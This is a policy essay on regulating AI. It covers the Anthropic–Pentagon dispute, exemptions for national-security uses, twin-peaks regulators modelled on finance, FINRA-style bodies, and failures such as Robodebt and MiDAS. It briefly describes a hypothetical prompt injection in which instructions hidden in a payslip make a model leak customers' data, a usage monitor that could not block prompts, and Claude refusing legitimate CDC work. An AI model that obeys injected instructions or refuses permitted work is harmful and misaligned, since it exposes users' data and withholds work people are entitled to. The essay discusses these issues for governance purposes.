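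In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute argues instead that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. It contends that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology creates an operational risk even if it doesn't intend sabotage. This is a serious objection, since nobody elected Anthropic and another company might impose worse conditions. But an agreement to permit every lawful use protects people only where Congress has legislated, and Amodei's example is of a practice that Congress has left legal.

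Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk under two statutes, which led to two lawsuits. On 27 August the federal court in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for it. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought in late November that the court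 would probably agree.

The lawsuits concern whether the government could punish Anthropic, so they won't settle whether an agency may use AI to monitor Americans. Even so, the dispute brought together the agendas on catastrophic risk and present harms. In *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), the civil-liberties groups ACLU and CDT asked the Washington court to let them support Anthropic, a company best known for its work on catastrophic risk. More than 100 Google employees asked for similar limits on military use of Gemini, according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

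### What a company's own limits can do

Anthropic's refusal made a private negotiation public and gave Congress a specific question about surveillance to answer. Contract terms are weak protection for the people under surveillance.

Anthropic couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it couldn't check whether the department kept to the company's limits. The government version of Claude had a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt, but Anthropic couldn't see the scores and the monitor couldn't block anything. Fortune reported that Anthropic also built the limits into its models, but the court found that the usage policy was "a purely contractual limit".

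Training a model to refuse certain requests would be harder to evade, but it can block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

The Pentagon can also change suppliers. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. The California ruling doesn't oblige the Pentagon to use Claude, and MeriTalk reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June.

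Microsoft had more control in 2025, because it ran the service itself. That August, the *Guardian* and its partners reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. In September, Microsoft said it had found evidence supporting parts of the report and switched off some of the unit's storage and AI services. It relied on its own business records and didn't look at the customer's data. According to the *Guardian*, the unit had already moved the recordings elsewhere, so withdrawing the services couldn't end the surveillance.

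SB 53 makes developers publish "generally applicable" restrictions on a model's use. These wouldn't include special terms for one customer, so the law doesn't help outsiders learn what a company has agreed with a government. A legislature could require developers to disclose that they have given a government looser terms and which kinds of restriction they have removed. Neither disclosure would reveal anything about operations.

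### How to narrow an exemption

A drafter can limit an exemption in several ways without giving up secrecy.

An exemption should cover a specified activity, never a whole agency or product, and should list the duties it removes. An intelligence service may need relief from publishing a register entry, but it can still test a model for errors, keep logs and obey a ban on social scoring. The AI Act explains its rule on systems with several purposes mainly in a recital, but the rule belongs in the binding text. A named official should sign a dated statement of why the exemption applies, so a court or inspector can later check the reason.

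**Reports to a cleared body.** An exempt agency can send its incident reports and impact assessments to people with security clearance. One model is Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge whose office approves surveillance warrants and inspects the agencies that use them. The body would need engineers as well as judges, and the power to suspend a system. This may be the most useful of these choices for catastrophic risk, because a model could escape its operators' control on a classified network without any civilian regulator hearing of it. California can't hold classified federal reports, so Congress would have to require the reporting. A president can order something similar, as the Biden administration did in October 2024 with a framework that prohibited some AI uses by national-security agencies and required yearly inventories of high-impact ones, but a later president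 can revoke such an order without a vote.

A sunset date forces legislators to reconsider an exemption. In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice allowed governments to order the general retention of communications data only during a serious, genuine threat, for a limited period and subject to independent review. But expiry dates alone can become a formality. Congress has set several for section 702, which lets American agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants, and renewed the law in 2012, 2018 and 2024. A better clause would stop the legislature from renewing an exemption until the cleared body had reported on how agencies used it.

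Agencies could publish yearly totals of uses, alerts, errors and complaints, as the Metropolitan Police does, and release fuller records after a fixed number of years. They could also follow SB 53's redaction rule for developers, which would require them to explain what they removed and keep the full version. A court that later heard a complaint would then at least have the records.

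## Choosing between one regulator and two

A legislature that wants to reduce both catastrophic risk and present harms has to decide whether one regulator should read the incident reports, check the audits and inspect the agencies that claim an exemption, or whether each goal needs its own regulator. Financial regulators faced a similar choice in the 1990s, because they try both to keep banks solvent and to stop them from mistreating customers. Several countries have since given each goal to a separate regulator, a structure called "twin peaks".

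### From Taylor's pamphlet to Britain's split

Michael Taylor, a former Bank of England official, proposed twin peaks in a 1995 pamphlet. At the time, most countries had one regulator for banks, another for insurers and another for securities firms, although a single company could increasingly sell all three kinds of product. Taylor wanted to divide regulators by goal instead. A stability commission would guard against systemic risk, which in finance means the danger that one firm's failure brings down others. A separate commission would protect consumers.

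Australia was the first country to try the two-regulator model. Godwin and Schmulow's *The Genealogy and Topography of Twin Peaks* traces the decision to the Wallis Inquiry, a government review of the financial system that began in 1996. In 1998 Australia gave prudential regulation, which means checking that firms can absorb losses and pay what they owe, to a new authority called APRA. It gave conduct regulation, which covers how firms treat customers and behave in markets, to the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC). The Netherlands divided the work between its central bank and a markets authority in 2002, and Belgium, New Zealand and South Africa later adopted similar structures.

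Before the 2008 crisis, Britain had merged its financial regulators into one, the Financial Services Authority. Parliament abolished it after the crisis. Since April 2013 the Prudential Regulation Authority, now part of the Bank of England, has supervised the soundness of banks and insurers, and the Financial Conduct Authority has supervised how financial firms behave. At the time of the split, officials expected about 2,000 firms to answer to both.

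### Why one body may neglect one of its goals

Conduct regulation and prudential regulation suit different people. Godwin and Schmulow note that conduct regulators tend to hire lawyers, who punish misconduct after it happens, while prudential regulators tend to hire economists, who give guidance beforehand. The two goals can also conflict, and a single regulator would settle that conflict in private. For example, customers of a failing bank may be better off if it stays open, while the financial system may be safer if the regulator closes it.

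Taylor wrote in 2009 that when one agency supervises both banks' soundness and their conduct, "at least one of them is likely to be done badly". History suggests that either job can suffer. According to Godwin and Schmulow, conduct came to dominate at Britain's FSA before the crisis, and Northern Rock, HBOS and RBS then collapsed under its supervision. In the United States, consumer protection suffered. In 1994 Congress gave the Federal Reserve, which also supervised banks' soundness, the power to ban unfair mortgage lending, but the Fed adopted broad rules only in July 2008, after the mortgage market had failed. Congress responded by creating a separate Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

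Godwin and Schmulow go further and conclude that one agency can't enforce both kinds of rule. The crisis doesn't prove that, because politicians had also encouraged the FSA to go easy on a profitable industry, and a separate prudential regulator might have gone easy on it too.

Having two regulators also makes it easier for a government to stop work on one goal. In 2025 the Trump administration told the staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau to stop almost all their work, while other agencies kept examining banks for soundness. A government could cut the consumer work of a merged agency just as thoroughly, but fewer people would notice.

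### How the split has performed

Australia has the longest record with two regulators, and both have failed badly. The insurer HIH collapsed in 2001, less than three years after APRA opened, with a shortfall of up to A$5.3 billion. In 2018 a royal commission under Kenneth Hayne found that financial firms had charged customers for advice they never received, including some who had died. Its interim report criticised both regulators for weak enforcement. ASIC had rarely gone to court over misconduct, and APRA never had.

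Hayne nevertheless recommended keeping the twin peaks model. APRA and ASIC already had a memorandum on working together, but Hayne wanted a legal duty to cooperate and share information, and a new body to assess how well both regulators performed. Australia adopted these proposals. The lesson for AI is that giving a regulator a single goal doesn't ensure that it enforces the law.

Separate regulators also have to deal with problems that fall within both their remits. The Dutch bank DSB failed in October 2009 after a campaigner, angry about the expensive insurance it had sold with its mortgages, urged customers to withdraw their money. A conduct problem became a solvency problem within weeks. In Britain, TSB botched a move to a new computer system in April 2018 and locked many customers out of their accounts. The FCA and PRA investigated together and fined the bank a total of £48.65 million,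 but not until December 2022.

British law tries to manage the boundary in three ways. The two regulators must coordinate and publish a memorandum explaining how. The Treasury can decide which takes the lead on a subject. The PRA can also stop the FCA from taking an action that would probably threaten financial stability, a power that Godwin and Schmulow think is unique among twin-peaks countries. When stability and consumer protection conflict, the law puts stability first, but at least it does so openly.

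Comparisons between countries don't settle which structure works better. Under twin peaks, Australia's big banks stayed profitable through the 2008 crisis, but its government guaranteed deposits and Chinese demand supported its economy. The Netherlands also had twin peaks and still had to nationalise one large bank and put €10 billion into another. Singapore, with a single regulator, avoided bank failures. The case for separation depends more on the reasoning about neglect than on measured results.

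### What the split would look like for AI

A safety regulator for AI would examine the few companies that train frontier models. It would test models before release, inspect security, receive reports of lost control and have the power to halt training or deployment. With so few companies to oversee, it could give each one a permanent team, as the Federal Reserve did in 2014 when it assigned 15 to 20 staff exclusively to each of the eight largest American banking groups. A conduct regulator would examine how AI systems treat people, whatever the size of the model. It would review selection rates, wrongful denials and complaints, and could order a lender or employer to reopen past decisions.

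In Davies and Smakman (2024), in *New rules?*, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, offers practical advice on running such regulators. It commissioned case studies of how Britain regulates medicines, carbon emissions and finance, where the study covered both consumer protection and stability. Davies and Smakman then drew six lessons for AI. They don't prescribe a number of regulators, and three regimes in one country couldn't show which number is best, but several of the lessons would improve either design:

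- Regulators and independent bodies should develop the tests, because companies that write their own can game them.
- Legislators should be wary of telling a regulator to promote innovation or competitiveness as well, since this can weaken safety without much public benefit. Britain gave both the FCA and the PRA a secondary duty of this kind in 2023.
- People need somewhere to take a complaint, such as an ombudsman, whose records would also show the regulator where harm is occurring.

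An ombudsman matters most for present harms. A rejected borrower can't do much with a safety regulator's model evaluation, however good it is.

### Europe's AI Office and New York's financial department

The EU splits AI supervision among several bodies, as a twin peaks system does, but it divides the work by model and use rather than by goal. The AI Office supervises general-purpose models, national market surveillance authorities supervise high-risk uses, and bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, can obtain the documentation for high-risk systems and request technical tests. The AI Office has to consider fundamental rights as well as weapons and loss of control, so it has the FSA's problem of two goals under one management. It is also part of the European Commission, which promotes the European AI industry. The equality bodies are in an even weaker position, because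 companies don't have to produce most of the documentation until the delayed high-risk rules start.

New York has put its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises both the soundness and the conduct of banks and insurers. The office makes rules and receives companies' reports. From 2028 it must also report each year to the governor and legislature, and it may recommend changes to the RAISE Act. It can fine companies only $1,000 a day, for missing or false ownership statements, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The attorney general seeks the larger penalties.

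The department also has experience with algorithmic bias. In 2019 customers complained that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits than men. The department examined data on about 400,000 applicants and reported in 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination, though it criticised how the bank explained its decisions. Investigators with that experience could help the new office, which would be a spillover between the two agendas. But the Act doesn't require them to work together, and the office's statutory job concerns catastrophes.

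### An American regulator modelled on FINRA

In the United States, the debate in 2026 has been about who should run a safety regulator. Most proposals copy the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes and enforces rules for stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) explains that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Companies must join and fund the body, and a government agency can direct it or veto its rules.

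The idea spread after the government began intervening in model releases case by case. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to disable its Fable 5 model, and the White House put similar pressure on OpenAI. Google then published a plan based on FINRA. In July Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed an American-led body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary, according to *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). Days later Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) described a similar Trump administration plan that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped write.

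The administration drafted an executive order but didn't issue it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new rules, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves first, according to the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn (李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). In late September the three companies were planning their own Standards Authority for Frontier AI, without government oversight, and hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that the authority would set standards for testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors. Nobody had yet said what it could do to a company that broke those standards.

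This version keeps FINRA's reliance on industry but lacks what makes FINRA a regulator, since no agency could overrule the new authority and no law would compel a developer to join. The companies didn't expect Meta or most developers of open models to take part at first. The reported candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, who runs METR, although the companies hadn't yet approached everyone on their list. METR evaluates models, so if Barnes took the job, the head of an evaluator would be advising the body that certifies evaluators.

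Thomas's design, which needs a statute, is much stronger. It would cover any company with a model trained using at least 10^26 operations. Independent members would outnumber industry members on the board by two or three, and a government supervisor could write a rule itself if the body failed to. A levy on computing providers would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten its budget. Thomas also expects developers to want rules enforced against their rivals, which would discourage the body from being lenient.

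FINRA's history gives a reason to doubt that last point. In 1996 the SEC took action against FINRA's predecessor, NASD, for failing to police share dealers who avoided certain price quotes, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. The dealers were rivals, but they all gained from the practice and ordinary investors paid for it. AI developers have a similar shared interest on present harms, because none of them benefits much if the others have to test for bias. The 1996 case led to a board with a public majority, and in November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let it return to an industry majority, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). A legislature that copies FINRA should therefore write the public majority into the statute.

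Critics disagree about what to build instead. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, argues in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader* (2026) that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight. Gadinis, in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* (2026), worries more about the president's power over agencies. Since the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* in June, the president can dismiss the heads of every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. Gadinis would have an independent board write standards and outside auditors check compliance, as in accounting. The international accounting board began in 1973 as a professional club and cut its ties with industry in 2001, after the SEC refused to recognise its rules unless it did so. That precedent suggests an industry body can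 become independent, but only when a government can withhold something the body wants.

None of these plans would create a conduct regulator. Thomas wants rules "against catastrophic AI risk", and the authority the companies propose would concentrate on frontier models. FINRA mostly does conduct work. It licenses brokers, investigates bad advice and runs an arbitration service for customers with complaints. The AI proposals borrow its structure but have no equivalent of this work for borrowers or job applicants.

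### Where the comparison with banks breaks down

A bank needs a licence, so a financial regulator knows whom it supervises and can close a firm by withdrawing its licence. Anyone can put a hiring tool on the market, so a regulator would first have to find the vendors and their customers. Registers and notices therefore matter much more for AI than for banks.

Bank regulators can also measure what worries them. Under international rules, a bank with £100 billion of risk-weighted assets must hold at least £4.5 billion of the highest-quality capital, so a bank with £4 billion is £500 million short. No comparable figure exists for the chance that a company loses control of its AI agents. There is one for discrimination, because anyone with the right data can calculate a ratio of selection rates. Prudential regulators therefore have the better measures in finance, but conduct regulators would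 have them in AI. Without a good measure of the risk, an AI safety regulator would need wide discretion, which makes capture by the companies it supervises more dangerous.

The regulators' purposes differ as well. Paech, in *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, points out that after 2008 financial supervisors could agree on stability as a goal. Governments have no such agreement about AI, because they also disagree about privacy, competition and free expression. Paech still thinks AI regulation should follow finance in treating activities that create the same risk alike, whatever technology performs them. A logistic regression and a frontier chatbot used for credit decisions would then fall under the same fairness rule.

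AI also affects people in every sector, so a single conduct regulator would have to understand mortgages, hospital triage, policing and school exams. Britain has avoided this by leaving AI to existing regulators, which know their sectors but may have no power over the models. Sheldon Mills, an executive director of the FCA, says more than a quarter of British consumers already trust chatbots for financial advice, and the FCA doesn't regulate that advice (The Next Web's *A senior FCA official says Britain should weigh regulating AI models directly*). Mills suggested that the FCA review the limits of what it regulates within months and consider powers to audit algorithms for fairness.

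Taylor Owen, a Canadian researcher on technology policy, has come close to proposing a split. Owen told a parliamentary committee that consumer products such as chatbots belong under an online-harms regulator, while emergencies involve "a very different set of risks" (openparliament.ca). But Owen expects several regulators, each with its own sector and type of AI, rather than one conduct body. The more practical version of twin peaks for AI seems to be a new safety regulator for frontier developers, with existing sector regulators handling conduct and sharing a team of engineers. Without that team, a small labour inspectorate would have to rely on vendors to explain their own software.

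### One loan model under both designs

Suppose a bank uses a frontier model to score 10,000 loan applications a month, 2,000 of them from a minority group. It approves 60% of the other applicants and 42% of the minority applicants, although their finances are similar. At equal rates it would approve 1,200 minority applicants a month instead of 840, so the unfairness deprives 360 people of a loan every month. The model also fails a security test, in which testers hide instructions in an uploaded payslip and get it to reveal other customers' data in 12 of 100 attempts. The same trick works on agents that other companies have built on the model.

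A single regulator would receive both findings and could address them in one order. But the security flaw threatens every company that uses the model, so the director would probably put the best engineers on it. A six-month delay in the fairness inquiry would mean that another 2,160 people lose loans. The delay might be defensible, but people outside the regulator might not know it had made that choice.

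With two regulators, the fairness inquiry goes ahead, and the conduct regulator can order the bank to reconsider the rejected applicants. But if the developer fixes the security flaw by releasing a new version, the fairness results no longer apply. The safety regulator may also want the old version shut down while the conduct regulator still needs it to check past decisions.

Current and proposed arrangements would handle the two problems as follows.

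| Arrangement | Unfair loan scores | Failed security test |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | The national financial supervisor, under the high-risk rules from December 2027 | The AI Office, if the model poses systemic risk |
| United Kingdom | The FCA, through its rules for lenders | No regulator of the developer; the AI Security Institute tests some models by agreement |
| New York | The Department of Financial Services, if the state supervises the lender | The same department only if the failure counts as a critical safety incident, which is unlikely without an injury |
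| The companies' planned authority | Nobody | The authority, if the developer takes part |

Paech mentions a further gap in the European answer. The high-risk rules exempt systems in use before the rules take effect, so a bank that introduces the model in 2027 could avoid them until it significantly changes the system.

A statute with two regulators could prevent most of the conflicts between them by imposing a few specific duties. Each regulator would have to send the other any finding about a model within a few days and state which version it concerns. The developer would keep the old version on an isolated machine for the conduct regulator's auditors. The safety regulator could pause the fairness case in an emergency, as the PRA can stop the FCA, but only for 30 days at a time and with written reasons. Neither regulator would close its file until the same version had passed both tests.

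## Trying the tools on past public-sector failures

Governments have used software similar to the imaginary bank's on real people, and inquiries, courts and auditors have established much of what went wrong. In the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal, Australia's Robodebt and Michigan's MiDAS, agencies wrongly accused people of owing money. For each case, a drafter needs to know whether duties on frontier developers would have applied, and whether the same duties would have helped if the law had imposed them on the agency.

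### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The Dutch tax administration has paid parents an allowance towards childcare since 2005. It pays in advance, and in the early years it sometimes didn't check a claim until five years later. In 2013 the media exposed a Bulgarian gang that had collected other benefits using fake addresses, and ministers demanded a harder line on fraud.

The administration began to check more applications before paying, and it used a risk-scoring model to choose which ones. According to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, the model learned from examples of correct and incorrect applications and used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Staff then checked the selected applications by hand.

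The model influenced whom officials checked, but the worst damage came from how they treated parents' mistakes. Under the "all or nothing" approach, a missing signature could cost a family its allowance for the whole year. Suppose a parent received €12,000 and owed an €800 contribution of her own, but paid only €500 of it. A proportionate rule would have reclaimed a few hundred euros, but the administration reclaimed all €12,000. If officials also blamed the debt on malice or gross negligence, she couldn't get an income-based payment plan and had to repay €500 a month for two years. They applied this label to 25,000 to 35,000 people from 2012 to 2019, and a later random check found it unjustified in 94% of cases.

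Officials also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used a suspect childcare agency, without examining each family. They had a financial reason to look for errors, because the benefits department had received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by cutting incorrect payments.

The administration received warnings as early as 2009, when the government's own lawyer advised that it could reduce an allowance instead of cancelling it. It chose the stricter option, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, accepted this. In March 2017 an internal legal expert, Sandra Palmen, recommended in a memo that one group of about 300 families be compensated. Managers rejected the advice and did not tell the minister responsible. The National Ombudsman also recommended compensation that August, but ministers treated the group as an isolated case.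 Members of parliament saw the important parts of Palmen's memo only in autumn 2020.

Journalists and members of parliament kept asking questions until the government changed its position in 2019. That October the Council of State abandoned its earlier case law, and in December the cabinet introduced proportionate repayments. The data protection authority did not find the risk model discriminatory until 2020. In November 2021 it fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully processing personal data (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Besluit tot boeteoplegging*, 2021).

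For many families, the harm has taken longer to repair than it took to cause. By the end of 2025 the government had recognised 43,753 parents as victims and awarded them an average of about €40,400 each, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026). The government told parliament that the whole operation had cost about €6.9 billion (Tweede Kamer, *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden*, 2026). Courts had ordered the compensation office 17,937 times to decide a case by a set date, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines.

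### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*, and Information Age reports that 526,000 people received debt notices. The Department of Human Services divided a person's yearly pay from tax records by the number of fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported while on benefits, a calculation that needed no model.

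Suppose a student worked full time for half the year and earned A$26,000, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging makes it look as if she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If her benefit falls by 60 cents for each dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight (a simplified version of the real rules), the software calculates an overpayment of A$510 per fortnight, or A$6,630 in total. The department would then add a 10% penalty, even though she owed nothing.

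Averaging predated Robodebt, but back then staff reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for exact figures. The Royal Commission found that the department had reversed the burden of proof, so that people had to disprove the average with payslips up to five years old. According to its account in the Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023), the department sent out 20,000 notices a week from September 2016. To save money, officials left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. By late January 2017 they had used averages to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

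Lawyers in another department, Social Services, had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, which bases benefits on actual fortnightly income. The March 2015 proposal to cabinet didn't mention averaging and said no new legislation was needed. In *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services while that proposal was being prepared, and that another had done so by misleading the Commonwealth Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared four other people. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because criminal courts couldn't hear key admissions made to the Commission.

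Staff also warned their superiors. In February 2017 Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, emailed the department's secretary about a "very dramatic change" in how it calculated debts, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. She retired that year after her warnings that the government was "stealing" went unheeded, The Canberra Times reports. According to The Northern Daily Leader, the Royal Commission concluded that the secretary had been uninterested in hearing about problems from anyone.

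Outside checks failed as well. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal cancelled debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The department corrected those cases and carried on with the rest, which was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 a law firm sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, but officials never had it finalised.

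Two people's lawsuits forced the government to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, its senior legal adviser, who said in September 2019 that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. The government conceded one of the cases, *Amato*, and stopped relying on averages in November. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled debts of A$1.751 billion. Ministers had expected the package containing Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million to settle a renewed class action.

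### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency started using MiDAS, a system that cost about $47 million, to detect fraud. The software followed fixed rules, comparing claimants' answers with employers' records and sending claimants multiple-choice questions when the two differed. Many of these questions went to online accounts that people no longer checked. If someone didn't reply within about ten days, the software could record a finding of fraud without any employee looking at the case. It also sometimes spread a quarter's pay evenly over the weeks, the same mistake Robodebt made.

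Michigan's penalty was four times the disputed amount, so a person accused of wrongly collecting $2,000 could owe $10,000 before interest, and the agency could take the money from wages and tax refunds. The agency later reviewed 22,427 accusations that the software had made alone and found no fraud in 93% of them. A wider review put the error rate at 85% for about 40,000 automated cases and 44% for about 22,600 cases in which staff took some part. Those two error rates imply roughly 44,000 wrong accusations.

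Lawyers for claimants sued in federal court and complained to the US Department of Labor in spring 2015. The state agency stopped making fully automated accusations later that year, and the Labor Department then told every state that software alone could not decide that someone had committed fraud. By August 2017 the state agency had refunded about $21 million. That December the legislature cut the penalty for a first offence. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that victims could seek damages from the state for denying them due process, and the state settled for $20 million.

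### Why developer rules would not have applied

SB 53 would have done nothing in any of these cases, even if it had been in force. Michigan and Australia used fixed rules and arithmetic, so there was no training run to measure. The Dutch model learned from data, but it was a classifier for benefit applications, and nothing in the inquiry's account suggests that its training came near the compute threshold.

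Without the threshold, a law would still have missed most of the people responsible. One covering every software vendor might have reached the companies that supplied MiDAS, but Michigan's legislature set the fourfold penalty. Dutch officials chose to reclaim whole allowances, and Australian officials chose to rely on averages. Governments can carry out such policy decisions with or without software.

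The harm also wouldn't have met SB 53's definition. Australia cancelled more than US$1 billion in debts, but these built up over four years and weren't property damage. The EU AI Act's wider definition might have covered the harm, though Robodebt's makers could argue that its calculation, a division by 26, isn't artificial intelligence.

### Trying the same tools on the agency

| What was missing | Netherlands | Robodebt | Michigan |
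|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Courts accepted all-or-nothing recovery until 2019; the use of nationality broke data-protection law | None for debts based on averages alone | Automated accusations led to successful due-process claims |
| Notice | Officials didn't explain decisions clearly | Letters didn't explain averaging | Questions went to accounts people no longer opened |
| Human review | Staff checked files but presumed fraud | Officials removed it for most debts | None in the automated cases, and poor in many others |
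| Appeal | Slow, and judges long deferred to the administration | The tribunal corrected single debts, but not the method | People often learned of the accusation too late |
| Action on warnings | Managers rejected the 2017 memo | Officials left the 2018 legal opinion in draft | The agency changed course after a lawsuit |

Incident reports would have helped most in Michigan, where someone who reviewed 20 of the automated accusations should have found 18 or 19 mistakes. If reviewers independent of the agency had been required to check a monthly sample and report the results to the Labor Department, the practice could have ended within weeks. In Australia, the problem was on the news by the end of 2016, and the Royal Commission regarded early 2017 as the moment to abandon or drastically revise the scheme. Another report would have added nothing to what ministers already knew. A rule that automatically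 suspended debt collection once the tribunal had cancelled a set share of disputed debts would have been more useful.

A requirement to publish the rules would have suited Robodebt better, because officials needed to keep income averaging hidden. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies publish the business rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and explain them in plain language. Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member, criticised the scheme's legality in print once he understood how it worked, and could have done so before it began if the rules had been public. In the Netherlands, publishing the model's indicators might have exposed the one based on citizenship. It would have done less to prevent all-or-nothing recovery of benefits, which the administration had openly defended in court.

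An audit depends on the evidence the auditor receives. In Australia, officials first gave the Ombudsman only a new opinion that supported averaging. When the Ombudsman asked for earlier advice, they handed over the 2014 opinion with a false explanation of why it no longer mattered. In April 2017 the Ombudsman reported that the system's business rules accurately reflected the law, and ministers used that conclusion against critics for two years. The audit made the scheme harder to stop than if there had been no audit. The Royal Commission therefore proposed a legal duty on officials to help the Ombudsman, and a body with power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias.

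A bias audit would have been useful in the Dutch case but would have found only part of the problem. Even if the administration had removed citizenship from the model and selected Dutch and foreign parents at equal rates, officials would still have taken a year's allowance from any parent who had forgotten a signature. An audit has to include what happens to people after the software selects them.

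Taylor and Palmen both warned their superiors, who could ignore them. A protected right to take a warning to parliament or an ombudsman would have mattered more than protection against dismissal. With that right, Palmen could have shown her memo to members of parliament in 2017, three years before they saw all the important parts. The Royal Commission also recommended better ways for frontline staff to give feedback, but these help only if managers want to hear it.

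Human review did not reliably prevent errors either. Dutch staff read the selected files, and Michigan cases that involved staff were still wrong 44% of the time. A reviewer who assumes someone is cheating, or who sees only the software's conclusion, will often confirm that conclusion. A rule should therefore give the reviewer the underlying records and the authority to drop the case, and require the agency to prove a debt before collecting it.

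The Netherlands already had legal limits on the use of data, but its second inquiry found that officials had disregarded them (the English summary is the House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht*, 2024). The inquiry blamed the cabinet, parliament, the agencies and the courts, and warned that "It could happen again tomorrow". It recommended more money for the data protection authority, which would address the fourth and fifth questions better than another list of duties.

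The authority's recent work shows how difficult enforcement remains. In autumn 2025 the news site Follow the Money reported that more than 50 of the tax administration's algorithms were unlawful, though the administration considers this exaggerated, according to *How the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens became a consultant to the Internal Revenue Service* (2025) by the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The authority asked for a plan instead of banning the tools. Its *Beoordeling Plan van Aanpak* (2026), published in February, called the plan a solid basis and threatened tougher enforcement if the work fell behind. The tax administration aims to finish testing the riskiest tools by 31 December 2026 and correct any faults afterwards. Bits of Freedom objects to a regulator acting as a consultant. An immediate ban might have disrupted tax collection, but the gentler approach harms people selected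 by a faulty tool.

### Amsterdam's abandoned model

Amsterdam is a rare example of a city that tested a model and then abandoned it. Its officials built Smart Check to choose which welfare applications staff should investigate. They excluded gender and nationality from its inputs, hired outside consultants to examine it, and asked for the views of a council representing welfare recipients, which opposed the idea. Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw* published an investigation of the project in June 2025.

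In tests, the first version wrongly flagged people without Dutch nationality more often than others. The developers reweighted the training data, which reduced the gap. But in a three-month pilot on real applications in 2023, the model instead wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often. It also didn't find more cases worth investigating than caseworkers did. The city ended the project after spending about €500,000, less than a ten-thousandth of what the Dutch government has spent on the childcare scandal.

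No frontier AI rule prompted Amsterdam's tests. Testing on past data didn't predict the bias that appeared in the pilot, so the city needed both kinds of test. Most importantly, it had decided in advance what would count as failure, and the responsible politician accepted the result. Caseworkers still choose whom to investigate, and they may be biased too. It would be sensible to require agencies to run a pilot like this and to take the same measurements of the staff the software is meant to replace.

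### General-purpose models in government offices

Supporters of frontier rules can fairly reply that these cases involved an earlier kind of software. Agencies now buy general-purpose models and agents instead of commissioning a classifier for one task. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their models to American federal agencies for $1. One model can now serve unrelated offices. Claude, for example, served both the Pentagon and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention before the government's break with Anthropic in February 2026.

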